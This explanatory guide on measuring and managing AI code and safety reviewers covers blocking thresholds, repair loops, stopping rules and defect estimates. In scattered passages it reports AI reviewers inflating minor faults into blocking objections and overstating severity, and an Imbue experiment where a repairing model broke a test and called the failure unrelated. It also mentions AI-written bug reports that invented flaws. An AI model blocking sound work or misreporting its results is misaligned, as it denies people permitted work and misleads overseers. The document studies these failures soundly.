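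With ordinary submissions, the principal can make a rougher check by comparing how often the reviewer finds fault with how often faults occur. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports both rates for a critic trained to check its own reasoning. The critic marked 23% of the steps as wrong, and an estimated 19.1% were wrong. So it wasn't rejecting everything, but similar rates don't show that it marked the right steps.

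For a safety argument, the engineer can delete four necessary steps from an accepted argument and restore them one at a time. The number of reported faults should still fall, but even the complete argument may have a gap. A quota is also easier to fill here than in code, because a reviewer can nearly always name another scenario that the argument hasn't excluded.

### Check whether minor points become blocking ones

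A reviewer under pressure to block may run out of serious faults and start to describe minor ones as serious. If the record of objections includes the reviewer's severity ratings, the principal can check for this by giving the objections to an engineer in random order, without the ratings or round numbers, and asking which ones should stop the work. If the reviewer calls every objection critical but the engineer would stop the work for a smaller share of them in later rounds, the reviewer has probably lowered its threshold for blocking as the serious defects disappeared.

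The principal can also add a few harmless blemishes, such as an unclear variable name and a misspelt comment, to a change that otherwise meets its requirements. If the reviewer blocks the change over those alone, it is treating minor points as grounds for blocking. The objections may still be true, which is why McAleese and colleagues had their contractors record nitpicks separately from invented problems. The author can fix a true minor point while the principal lets the work go ahead.

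An outsider can also underrate a fault. An engineer who doesn't know the rules on personal data may think account numbers in a log are just untidy. Before lowering the severity of an objection, the principal should ask the reviewer what harm the fault could cause if it isn't fixed, and check the answer against the written requirements.

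## Weigh the cost of a false block against a false approval

Whether a block should stand depends on how likely the work is to be defective and how much harm a false block or a false approval would do. A reviewer whose blocks are wrong nine times in ten may still be worth obeying if it guards against a disaster and each block delays the work by a few minutes.

### The probability at which to block

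Let *p* be the probability that the work has a defect, given everything the principal knows. Let *B* be the cost of a false block, including the delay, the author's time and the risk that a needless repair breaks something. Let *M* be the cost of a false approval, which is the harm the defect would do minus the cost of fixing it during review.

Blocking is a mistake only if the work is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Approving is a mistake only if the work is defective, so its expected cost is *pM*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

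*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*)

If a false block and a false approval would do equal harm, blocking is the better choice when the chance of a real defect is above 50%. This might apply to a change in the layout of an internal report, if a faulty layout and a needless delay would each waste about an hour. If a false approval would do 99 times as much harm as a false block, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%.

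In the deletion-job example, suppose a needless block costs $1,000 and permanently losing the invoices would cost $99,000. The principal should block the job if the chance of a defect that would destroy the invoices is above 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99,000), or 1%. If the company first makes a backup from which it could restore the invoices for $4,000, the threshold rises to 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 4,000), or 20%, because the defect is just as likely but would do much less damage.

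After a block, *p* is one minus the share of the reviewer's blocks that are wrong. In Mahmud's test, 84% of GPT-4.1's blocks were wrong when a tenth of the work was defective, so *p* is 16%. That is high enough to justify blocking the deletion job if there is no backup, but not if there is one. In either case, a conclusive test would be better than acting on the verdict. Without a backup, the expected cost is $840 for blocking and $15,840 for approving, so a $100 test is cheap.

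The same threshold applies to approvals. Llama 3.3 70B missed about a quarter of the defective modules in Mahmud's test. At the same defect rate, nearly 5% of the work it approved would be defective, so its approval alone would not justify running the deletion job without a backup.

### Why a good reviewer may be wrong most of the time

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the principal can choose between a strict reviewer and a lenient one. The table's unit of cost is one false block.

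| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 30% | 2% |
| False-approval rate | 1% | 20% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 294 | about 20 |
| Dangerous actions approved, on average | 0.2 | 4 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost the same | 294 | 24 |
| Total cost if a false approval costs 99 times as much | 314 | 416 |

About 94% of the strict reviewer's blocks are wrong, yet it is the better choice when false approvals are that costly. A high share of wrong blocks doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is obstructive. But high stakes don't always justify strictness. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the lenient reviewer would have the lower total cost, 218 against 307, even if a false approval were 99 times as costly as a false block.

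In the published figures for the check in Claude Code, the fast filter alone blocked 8.1 percentage points more of the harmless actions than the filter and the slower pass together, but it let through 10.4 points fewer of the dangerous ones. If one action in 100 is dangerous, using the filter alone makes sense only if a false approval is at least 77 times as bad as a false block. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a false approval has to be nearly 780 times as bad. These ratios are rough because Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 dangerous actions.

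A reviewer whose discrimination (*J*) is zero can't be defended on these grounds. Its verdict doesn't change *p*, so if *p* is already above the threshold, the principal should hold the work whatever the reviewer decides.

The threshold is also easy to abuse, since anyone can justify a block by naming a large enough disaster. If a false approval would be a million times as harmful as a false block, the threshold is about one in a million, and no practical set of known items is large enough to measure a probability that small. AI systems may also overstate how serious a fault is. In Agarwal's search for security flaws, agents assigned to challenge the severity scores lowered them in 8 of 9 cases, though that assignment would incline them to do so. The principal should set *M* for each kind of action, preferably before any dispute, and not take it from the reviewer's description of what might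 go wrong.

### OpenAI's formula for a single finding

A reviewer also has to decide which objections are worth raising at all. Trębacz and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's code reviewer in December 2025, say that they want findings that maximise this value:

*value* = *p* × *saving* − *checking* − (1 − *p*) × *false alarm*

Here *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *saving* is what a correct finding saves, *checking* is the cost of having a person verify it, and *false alarm* is the further damage if it is wrong. Suppose the saving is 100, checking is 10 and a false alarm is 20. The value is 100*p* − 10 − 20(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 30, which is positive when *p* is above 25%.

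Without the checking cost, the formula would have the same form as the blocking rule, and the threshold would be 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. The checking cost raises the threshold because somebody has to check a finding whether or not it is correct. A reviewer can reduce that cost by supplying an input that shows the failure. If this cuts the cost from 10 to 2, the threshold falls to about 18%.

Some correct findings aren't worth reporting, even when the reviewer is certain of them. If fixing a misspelt comment has a benefit of 5 and checking the finding takes effort worth 10, the reviewer loses 5 by reporting it. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

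A finding can also justify a comment but not a block. In the layout example, a 30% chance of a fault would exceed the 25% threshold for commenting but not the 50% threshold for stopping the work.

### Why OpenAI ships a less sensitive reviewer than it trains with

Trębacz and colleagues argue that people stop using a slow or noisy defence, however good it is technically, so they accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for fewer false alarms and more trust from developers. Given only the changed lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. A version trained for code review made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

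GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run code. A newer model with the same tools did better still on both. A company that faces too many false blocks should therefore check what the reviewer can see and run before asking it to be less strict. Users can also shift the balance between false blocks and false approvals through instructions. OpenAI tested instructions that ranged from reporting only faults that were critical and certain to sharing as many findings as possible.

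OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks that score a model's code during training. It prioritizes catching mistakes, and Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in this setting. One difference is that nobody has to investigate each alarm during training. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in daily use often has to infer the developer's intent from incomplete instructions.

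False alarms still matter in training, because a model that learns to pass an over-sensitive check may start writing overly cautious or stylised code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat training a reviewer for human users as a separate task, and warn that a single verifier used both to train models and to help people review code could fail at both.

### What OpenAI's acceptance figures measure

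OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

If 46% of the comments were correct, the average comment would have a value of about 25 at the costs in the earlier example, so it would be worth reporting. But the share of comments that authors act on can be higher or lower than the share that are correct. An author may follow a mistaken comment because a small edit is quicker than an argument, or ignore a correct one because the fault is minor or the deadline is close. Codex often helped make the changes, so some acceptances may reflect one AI system complying with another. The acceptance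 rate also leaves out defects that the reviewer never mentioned.

The gap between 46% and 53% is equally hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or the people responsible for that code may respond differently to comments. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both sets of code, though they acknowledge that the sets differ. In a separate test on known problems from OpenAI's own code, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code. That test used only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether new findings were right.

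Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. This is closer to what a principal wants to know, but they give no numbers.

### What unnecessary objections cost

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of the defects but raises so many false alarms that developers read only half of its comments. If they are as likely to skip correct comments as false ones, they learn of 45% of the defects. If another reviewer finds only 70% of the defects but developers read 90% of its comments, they learn of 63%. People can't skip a block as they can a comment, but they can override it without reading it or switch the reviewer off.

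Unfounded reports can take a lot of work to check, as the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found. In 2019 they began paying people who reported security flaws. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. Agarwal recounts that AI-generated submissions then pushed the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities below 5%.

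According to LWN, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could return under new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project ended the payments on January 31, 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports the maintainers' explanation that the prospect of money had tempted too many people to invent flaws.

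The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that junk reports had stopped being a problem by April, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%. In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools rather than the end of the payments, and points out that many other projects saw the same improvement.

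That improvement lowers the amount a correct report has to save to make the average report worth reading. If the formula's checking cost stays at 10 and its false-alarm cost at 20, the minimum is 580 when 5% of reports are correct and 180 when 15% are. Finding a real vulnerability in such a widely used program may well have saved more than 580, so the old reports could have been worthwhile for curl's users even while they exhausted the few people who had to read them.

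Better reports didn't reduce the workload, however. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one a day, and Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg describing long hours and pressure that the project had never experienced before. The formula treats the effort of checking each finding as fixed, but once a team has no time left, each new report delays the checking of another, so even correct objections can keep the team from getting to more important ones.

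### Not all review delay comes from false blocks

Review has slowed at many firms that use coding agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% without a significant rise in completed tasks. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), average review time in that version rose by 49%, comments per pull request by 35%, and the share sent back for changes from 13% to about 25%. Pull request size didn't change significantly.

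Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that a November version, with 655 firms and data up to August 2026, found a 56.1% increase in the time from submission to approval. Completed tasks rose by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call a borderline result.

None of these figures shows how many objections were wrong. People still did most of the reviewing, and AI tools wrote 23.3% of the review comments, so false blocks by AI reviewers are unlikely to explain most of the delay. Some of the delay came from pull requests waiting 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start. Chen and Stratton's model also allows for the possibility that agents produce drafts needing more repair. Company rules may also have become stricter. One engineer they interviewed described a new rule requiring senior approval of AI-generated code, introduced after AI-written changes caused outages.

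Woodruff reads the delay as a sign that review is working, because developers merged more code without a significant rise in bug reports. That seems plausible, but a count of bug reports can miss serious outages, and the study has no data on outages.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after AI agents arrived. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider shifts in software development. Without a similar control group, a company that compares review times before and after installing an AI reviewer could wrongly attribute such a shift to the reviewer.

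The Harvard interviews are still useful for estimating *B*. On one engineer's project, only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague looked at the engineer's work about once a week. A false block there could delay a change by a week, even if the engineer answered it in a minute. Where a reviewer is available at once, the same block might cause almost no delay.

Long delays may also encourage people to skip review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells developer analytics. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. However, the large increase in new code could also explain both changes.

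### When to favour precision and when to favour recall

Trębacz and colleagues' case for precision is strongest when people must check every objection by hand, mistakes are easy to reverse, and users can ignore the reviewer. Most comments on ordinary code fit this description. If a bug gets through, a test or a user will often reveal it, and the author can fix it the next day.

Agarwal favours precision for a similar reason. A false security report wastes a maintainer's time and makes the next report from the same source less credible. Agarwal's agents therefore tried to disprove each suspected flaw before anyone reported it, and rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Nobody knows how many real flaws they rejected, because most discarded candidates are never tested. The overflow in Little CMS was found only because Agarwal overrode a unanimous rejection.

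Recall matters more when the harm is irreversible and no later check would catch it. If an agent is about to delete the only copy of a database, the reviewer should stop it even on a small suspicion. The case for blocking is stronger still if a false block does little harm, for example because the agent can take a safer route or a person can check the action within a minute.

Someone who favours precision could reply that even here, a reviewer that people bypass prevents nothing. The strict reviewer in the earlier table catches 99% of the dangerous actions and the lenient one 80%. If people override more than about 19% of the strict reviewer's correct blocks and none of the lenient one's, the strict reviewer stops fewer dangerous actions than the lenient one. So the disagreement depends partly on how people behave after many false blocks, which a principal can measure by counting overrides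 and checking a sample of them. For irreversible actions, the principal can also make the reviewer harder to bypass.

Other kinds of review can also use a sensitive filter followed by a more careful second check, as Claude Code does, provided the second check rarely discards real defects. If the filter finds 95% of the defects and the second check keeps 90% of those, the two together catch about 86%.

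A principal who chooses precision should also put less trust in a clean review, because a reviewer told to report only what it is sure of may have left out possible problems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating such a review as a guarantee of safety.

For a plan or a safety argument, *p*, *B* and *M* may all be guesses, but rough ranges can be enough. If a false block would cost between $1,000 and $5,000 and a false approval between $50,000 and $1 million, the threshold lies between 0.1% and 9%. A principal who puts the chance of a serious flaw at 30% should block without refining the estimates. At 3%, the decision depends on where the costs fall within those ranges, so finding out more before choosing is worth the effort.

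Blocking isn't always the safer choice, either. If the work fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, a false block leaves the hole open and may itself cause irreversible harm. Even the deletion job has a deadline, because each day it stays blocked, the company keeps personal data longer than its own rule allows. *B* can therefore grow from round to round, so a block that was justified in the first week may not be in the sixth.

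## Decide whether another round will help

Another round makes sense only while a repair is more likely to fix the work than to break it. That can stop being true well before the reviewer approves, and you can't tell when from the verdicts alone.

### When a repair will probably do harm

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle of review and repair with four probabilities. Two are the reviewer's false-approval and false-block rates. The other two, which depend on who makes the repairs, are the chance that a repair fixes defective work and the chance that it damages sound work. From here on, *a* is the chance of a fix, *d* is the chance of damage and *b* is the probability that the work is already sound, replacing the letters' earlier meanings.

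A repair can fix the work only if it is defective, which has probability 1 − *b*, and can damage it only if it is sound. The expected change in the probability that the work is sound is therefore:

*gain* = (1 − *b*)*a* − *bd*

The gain is zero when *b* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *d*). Another repair will probably help if *b* is lower and do harm if *b* is higher.

Suppose a repair fixes defective work 60% of the time and damages sound work 10% of the time, and the work has a 50% chance of being sound. The first repair raises the probability that the work is sound by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, to 0.75. The second raises it to 0.825 and the third to 0.8475. Further repairs can't raise it past 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.857, because at that point a repair is as likely to damage the work as to fix it. If the probability had started at 0.95, one repair would have lowered it to 0.885.

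This calculation assumes that the author repairs the work in every round, whatever the verdict. If the author repairs only blocked work, *b* should be the probability that blocked work is sound, or the share of blocks that are wrong. At Farrag's corrected rates, with a tenth of the work defective, that share was about 35%. For the author in the example, the gain from a repair would then be about 0.36. Wu and colleagues measured a 32% chance of a fix and a 79% chance of damage in one experiment. An author with those rates would have a gain of about −0.07 and should leave the work alone. Whether to repair blocked work therefore depends on who makes the repair, even when the reviewer is the same.

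Wu and colleagues estimated *a* and *d* from up to 300 pairs of versions from before and after a repair, with each version labelled correct or incorrect. A company can do something similar with its past repairs by testing both versions for the confirmed defects. To measure damage, it can give the author items known to be sound, each with a mistaken objection, and count how many come back broken. Small samples limit these estimates just as they limit measurements of the reviewer.

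Work that reaches the stopping point can still be unsafe to use. At 0.857, one piece of work in seven is still defective. For the deletion job without a backup, the threshold for blocking is only 1%, so it could be right to stop repairing the job and still not run it. A conclusive test, a better author or a fresh start might help where another repair by the same author would not.

### Why approvals can rise while the work gets worse

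The share of work that a reviewer approves equals its false-approval rate plus *J* times the share that is sound. If the reviewer's error rates stay fixed and *J* is above zero, approvals fall when the work gets worse. But repairs made to satisfy the reviewer can make the remaining defects harder for that reviewer to notice. For example, if the share of sound work falls from 80% to 70% while the false-approval rate rises from 20% to 60% and the false-block rate stays at 10%, approvals rise from 76% to 81%.

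Resubmitting can also get defective work approved even when the reviewer's error rates don't change. If a reviewer approves 20% of defective versions and each round is an independent chance, an unfixed defect has a 74% chance of getting through within six rounds. The real chance is probably lower when the versions are nearly identical, since a reviewer's errors tend to recur. Safety arguments may be more at risk, because an author can reword the whole text each round without closing a gap in the reasoning, and no test will reveal that the gap remains.

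Wu and colleagues describe one such failure in a word problem about charges for every ten minutes. The first solution gave the correct answer, $75, but the reviewer approved it in only four of eight votes. The researchers had given the repair model a copy of the problem with ten minutes changed to seventeen, and it rewrote the solution to give $40. The reviewer still had the original problem, yet it approved the wrong answer in six of eight votes.

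### Five rounds of repair

That problem came from a stress test on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. A small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote, reviewed and repaired the solutions. Wu and colleagues altered a number or a condition in the copy of the problem used for repairs. They also ran the model in a favourable setting, with the correct problem throughout. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct.

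| Policy | Altered problem (500 cases) | Correct problem (200 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Five repairs, whatever the verdicts | 11.6% | 87.5% |
| Stopping rule | 72.2% | 84.5% |
| Fallback that keeps an earlier version | 74.2% | 81.0% |

The stopping rule collects eight votes on each version, updates the probability that the version is sound, and calls for a repair only if the expected gain is positive. In the stress test, it averaged 0.72 repairs per problem. It scored 60.6 percentage points higher than five fixed repairs, but only 2.2 points higher than no repair, a difference that chance could explain. Almost all of its advantage came from avoiding harmful repairs. The comparison with five fixed repairs also favors the stopping rule, because the fixed policy keeps rewriting solutions the reviewer has approved, which few real systems would do. A simpler rule that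 stopped once most of the eight votes were approvals scored 69.0%.

With the correct problem, always running five repairs did best. The first repair fixed 42% of the wrong solutions and damaged 2% of the right ones, so the stopping point was about 95%. The fifth fixed only about 3% of the remaining wrong solutions, probably because the easy errors had already been fixed. A success rate measured on first repairs will therefore overstate the success rate of a sixth. The rates also don't seem to have stayed constant in the stress test. With a 32% chance of a fix and a 79% chance of damage in every round, the share of correct answers should have settled near 29%, but it fell to 11.6%.

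The rule also assumes that the eight votes are independent of one another, given whether the solution is correct. Farrag and Mahmud both found that reviewers tend to repeat their mistakes on the same item, so eight approvals may provide little more evidence than one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The models in these experiments had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers corrupted the instructions on purpose. A current coding agent with the right instructions would probably do much less damage. But a milder mismatch is easy to create by accident. If the company gives its agent the reviewer's objection but not the rule about tax records, the agent will fix the deletion job without knowing the full requirement. The principal should check that the author and reviewer have the same version of the requirements before asking for another round.

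### Keep the earlier versions

The stopping rule fails without good estimates of the error rates. With Llama-3-8B, the reviewer's *J* was only 0.03, and the rule kept triggering harmful repairs because its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy was too high. Correct answers fell from 80.3% without repairs to 22.3% with them.

For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that needs no estimates. The first version stays in place unless a later one receives at least five more approvals out of eight, and the system uses whichever version is in place at the end. A version with four approvals can therefore never be replaced. With Llama, the fallback kept 79.3% of the answers correct. Because it is cautious, it misses some improvements when repair works well, as the 81.0% in the favourable setting shows. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five after trying nine margins on the same settings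 they report, so it may do slightly worse elsewhere.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives another reason to keep old versions. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote answers to 60 questions and revised them over six rounds in response to a critic. Choosing the best-scoring draft for each question, instead of the last, raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gain comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Still, the last draft was often not the best, and a single draft scored about as well on average as one revised over six rounds.

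For code, tests can replace the votes. An engineer can save every version, run the tests for all confirmed defects on each, and return to an earlier version if the latest repair made things worse.

### Repairs that go beyond the objection

A correct objection can also lead to a harmful repair. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), a report by the AI company Imbue on its own experiments, describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third made the repairs. In one task, Claude Opus correctly fixed a bug in how a web browser reads colours. The reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It reported the failure as unrelated and submitted the code.

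Imbue then took 15 tasks that the first agent had fully solved. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them. In six it asked for tests, and in two it pointed to possible errors in logic or at runtime. The repairs made one of these eight solutions worse, a damage rate of 12.5%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 53%.

Longer review comments led Sonnet to change more code. Across 64 trials, it changed an average of 46 lines when it received the full comments and 19 when it received summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9. In one task, Sonnet changed four lines after receiving the summary and kept passing 16 of 17 tests. Given the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files and passed only 8 tests. Imbue suggests the extra analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach. Somebody still needs the reviewer's evidence to test the objection,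 but the agent making the repair may do better with the failing input and a short description.

The simplest remedy was to change the instruction "Fix the issues identified" to let the agent skip any issue it wasn't confident of fixing. Imbue reports that every wording that allowed this removed Sonnet's worst failures. A person or a stronger model still has to deal with the skipped issues.

Review and repair did not significantly change the average score in Imbue's tests, but they sometimes helped. In one task, the first agent passed 22 of 23 tests, and all four combinations of model and comment length raised this to 23. Many other repairs made improvements that the tests didn't measure.

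### When reviewers want different repairs

Another round can also fail because the author receives incompatible instructions. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, also a company report, describes a single run in which an agent built a safer way for users to change their email address. Users had to enter a password and then confirm the change through a message to the old address. The agent built this correctly but left open an older route that let a program change the address immediately, without confirmation.

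In the first round, a security reviewer found this bypass and blocked the work. The agent then rejected every request on the old route that contained an email address. This broke other programs, which routinely sent back a user's whole record, including the address. The agent fixed that in the second round, and four reviewers then reported the bypass again. The system reached its limit and stopped after the third round, with 37 findings, seven of them blocking, and the bypass still open.

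Contrast Security blames the wording of the remedies. One reviewer said to reject an unauthorised change, another to strip the address from the request, and a third to ignore the address. The agent received these as separate items in one list and produced no repair that satisfied them all. But stripping the address and ignoring it have nearly the same effect, since both accept the request and leave the stored address alone. Only rejection conflicts with them, and the first repair had already broken other programs by rejecting requests. A person could have resolved the conflict with one instruction to accept the request but never change the email address through this route.

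One run isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and Contrast Security says most of its runs end with the problems resolved. The case is still a good reason to give the author one requirement per defect instead of one remedy per reviewer. The seven blocking findings may describe fewer than seven defects, since four reviewers reported the same bypass. Merging duplicates in the record of objections makes it easier to see whether the number of defects is falling.

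### How vetoes accumulate

Adding reviewers makes it harder for sound work to pass, even if each reviewer is fairly accurate. Suppose seven reviewers each wrongly block 6% of sound work, their errors are independent, and any one of them can stop the work. The chance that sound work passes all seven is 0.94⁷, or about 65%. To bring it back to 94%, the chance of passing a single reviewer, each reviewer's false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

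Shared errors make the problem smaller. If all seven reviewers always made the same mistakes, sound work would pass 94% of the time. Kohli's nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and seven with the same correlation would be worth about 2.1. By a rough estimate, sound work would then pass 88% of the time. Reviewers with different jobs, such as privacy and security, probably share fewer false objections than models answering the same question. They may also catch few of the defects the others miss, because a security reviewer isn't looking for privacy defects.

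The rule for ending the loop can lead to even more vetoes. One procedure from Qiu and Gill ends only if the reviewer finds no flaws on its first pass and the critic agrees at once. Any discussion between the two leads to another version of the work, even if they eventually agree that nothing was wrong. An objection that the reviewer withdraws can therefore still add a round and risk a needless edit to sound work. If a test disproves an objection, it is safer to close it and leave the work unchanged.

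### Estimate how many defects remain

The overlap between two reviews can give a rough idea of how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspection to 1992.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real defects, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the defects, then its 10 are two thirds of 15. The general formula, which Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive, is:

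*estimated total* = *found by the first* × *found by the second* ÷ *found by both*

Here that is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together the reviewers have found 14 different defects, so about one should remain. A small change in the number of shared defects can change the estimate a lot. With six shared defects instead of eight, the estimated total would be 20, and about four would remain.

The formula assumes that the two reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are likely to be false if the reviewers are similar models. Imagine a change with 30 defects, 12 of them obvious and 18 subtle. Each reviewer finds all the obvious ones and two subtle ones that the other misses. The formula gives 14 × 14 ÷ 12, or about 16 defects, and the reviewers have already found 16 between them. The principal would conclude that almost no defects were left, although 14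 remain.

Models share many of their errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate or related models share more. Models may also report only some of the defects present. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that older open models typically reported three or four of the vulnerabilities in a file that had nine. Llama 3.3 70B caught 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one each, but 46% in files that had nine. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this count bias in *MultiVulnBench*. If two reviewers both stop after the most noticeable defects, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

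Human inspections show the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

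False objections push the estimate the other way. If each reviewer in the first example adds two invented defects that the other doesn't report, the formula gives 14 × 12 ÷ 8 = 21. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading DNA samples create "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again, which makes the population look too large. The upward and downward errors can also cancel out and give a believable number by luck. Somebody therefore has to confirm the objections before counting them, which is difficult for a safety argument.

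The principal can't tell from the result that the assumptions have failed. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used overlap to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from a set of logs. When the estimate relied on two logs that lost records in the same outages, its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state in which the agent had left the system, raised this to 269. For the same reason, a second review by a person, or a set of tests, should give a better estimate than a second similar model. With two similar models, the principal should treat the result as a likely minimum. It is a good reason to keep looking if it is large, but a small estimate is weak evidence that few defects remain.

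### Tell a finished loop from one that has run out of rounds

Many systems limit repairs to three or five, usually without evidence for that limit. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested up to ten repairs with three low-cost models on tasks such as writing code, writing tests and translating programs. The first three or four repairs brought most of the improvement, and the gains were close to zero after five to seven. In one test-writing setup, the number of completed tasks rose by an average of 92% at the second repair, about 12% at the third and 2% at the sixth.

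A compiler or a set of tests checked each of those repairs, which makes them the easiest kind of case. Finding defects in a large body of text can take longer. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026), Claude agents checked 7,152 lines of instructions for a system of seven AI agents, with repairs between rounds. Over nine rounds they found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. In the eighth round, they found that one agent wrote a value as "priority_score" while the next expected "fix_priority", which could have made the system fail without any error message.

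A limit of three rounds would have missed all five defects that Calboreanu rated most serious. Each was a mismatch between files, and the early rounds had mostly examined one file at a time. The agents compared files properly only from the fourth round and read all eight together only from the sixth. The late discoveries therefore support showing the reviewer more of the material as much as they support adding rounds. The agents might have found the defects sooner if they had read all eight files together at the start.

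Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends two in a row. If a reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a remaining defect in each round, the defect will survive one round 60% of the time and two rounds 36% of the time, provided the rounds are independent. The second round helps less if the same model reviews again with the same blind spot. Two clean rounds are also hard to get with many reviewers. In the earlier example with seven independent reviewers, sound work would pass twice in a row only 42% of the time.

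Waiting for a critic to approve may not shorten the loop. In Shrivastava's test, that policy ran to the six-round limit on every question, just as it would have with no stopping rule. Stopping when the drafts no longer changed much in meaning used 38% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) with no detectable loss of quality. But a draft can also stop changing because the author doesn't know how to fix it. *AstroReview* (2025), which describes a system for reviewing telescope proposals, notes that the author may make only superficial edits while the reviewer repeats its comments. The system's loop ends early only when the text has barely changed and the score has moved by less than one point, and it never runs more than three rounds.

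Contrast Security proposes sending the work to a person if the number of blocking findings doesn't fall between rounds, or if the same finding appears twice running. This is a sensible trigger for a closer look, but it doesn't prove that the work is getting worse. Calboreanu's counts rose three times while the agents were still finding real defects, and a second review tends to add false findings anyway. Counting only confirmed defects gives clearer signals:

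| What the record shows | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Confirmed defects are falling, and old ones stay fixed | Run another round |
| The same confirmed defect survives two repairs | Give the author a failing input, or change the author |
| Repairs add defects about as fast as they remove them | Return to the best earlier version |
| Every new objection fails its test | Stop editing the work |
| Two requirements conflict | Have the principal choose between them |
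| Nobody can test the remaining objection | Get separate judgements from people who know the field |

A loop has converged when the latest version passes the test for every confirmed defect, fresh reviews of that version find nothing that anyone can confirm, and no objection is still open. If a loop stops because it has reached its round limit, any number of defects may remain. In Contrast Security's system, both endings looked the same from outside. The software should therefore record why the loop ended, list the open objections, and hold the work until someone with the authority to settle them has done so. If the company had limited the deletion job to six rounds, the loop would have ended with one reviewer demanding a log of every deleted account and another forbidding account numbers in it.

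## Set the reviewer's rewards and instructions

If a reviewer keeps blocking because its rewards or instructions favour fault-finding, more repairs won't stop the blocking. A company that trains its own reviewer can change both the rewards and the instructions, while one that buys a reviewer can usually change only the instructions, though it can ask the provider how the rewards work.

### How rewards set the threshold for objecting

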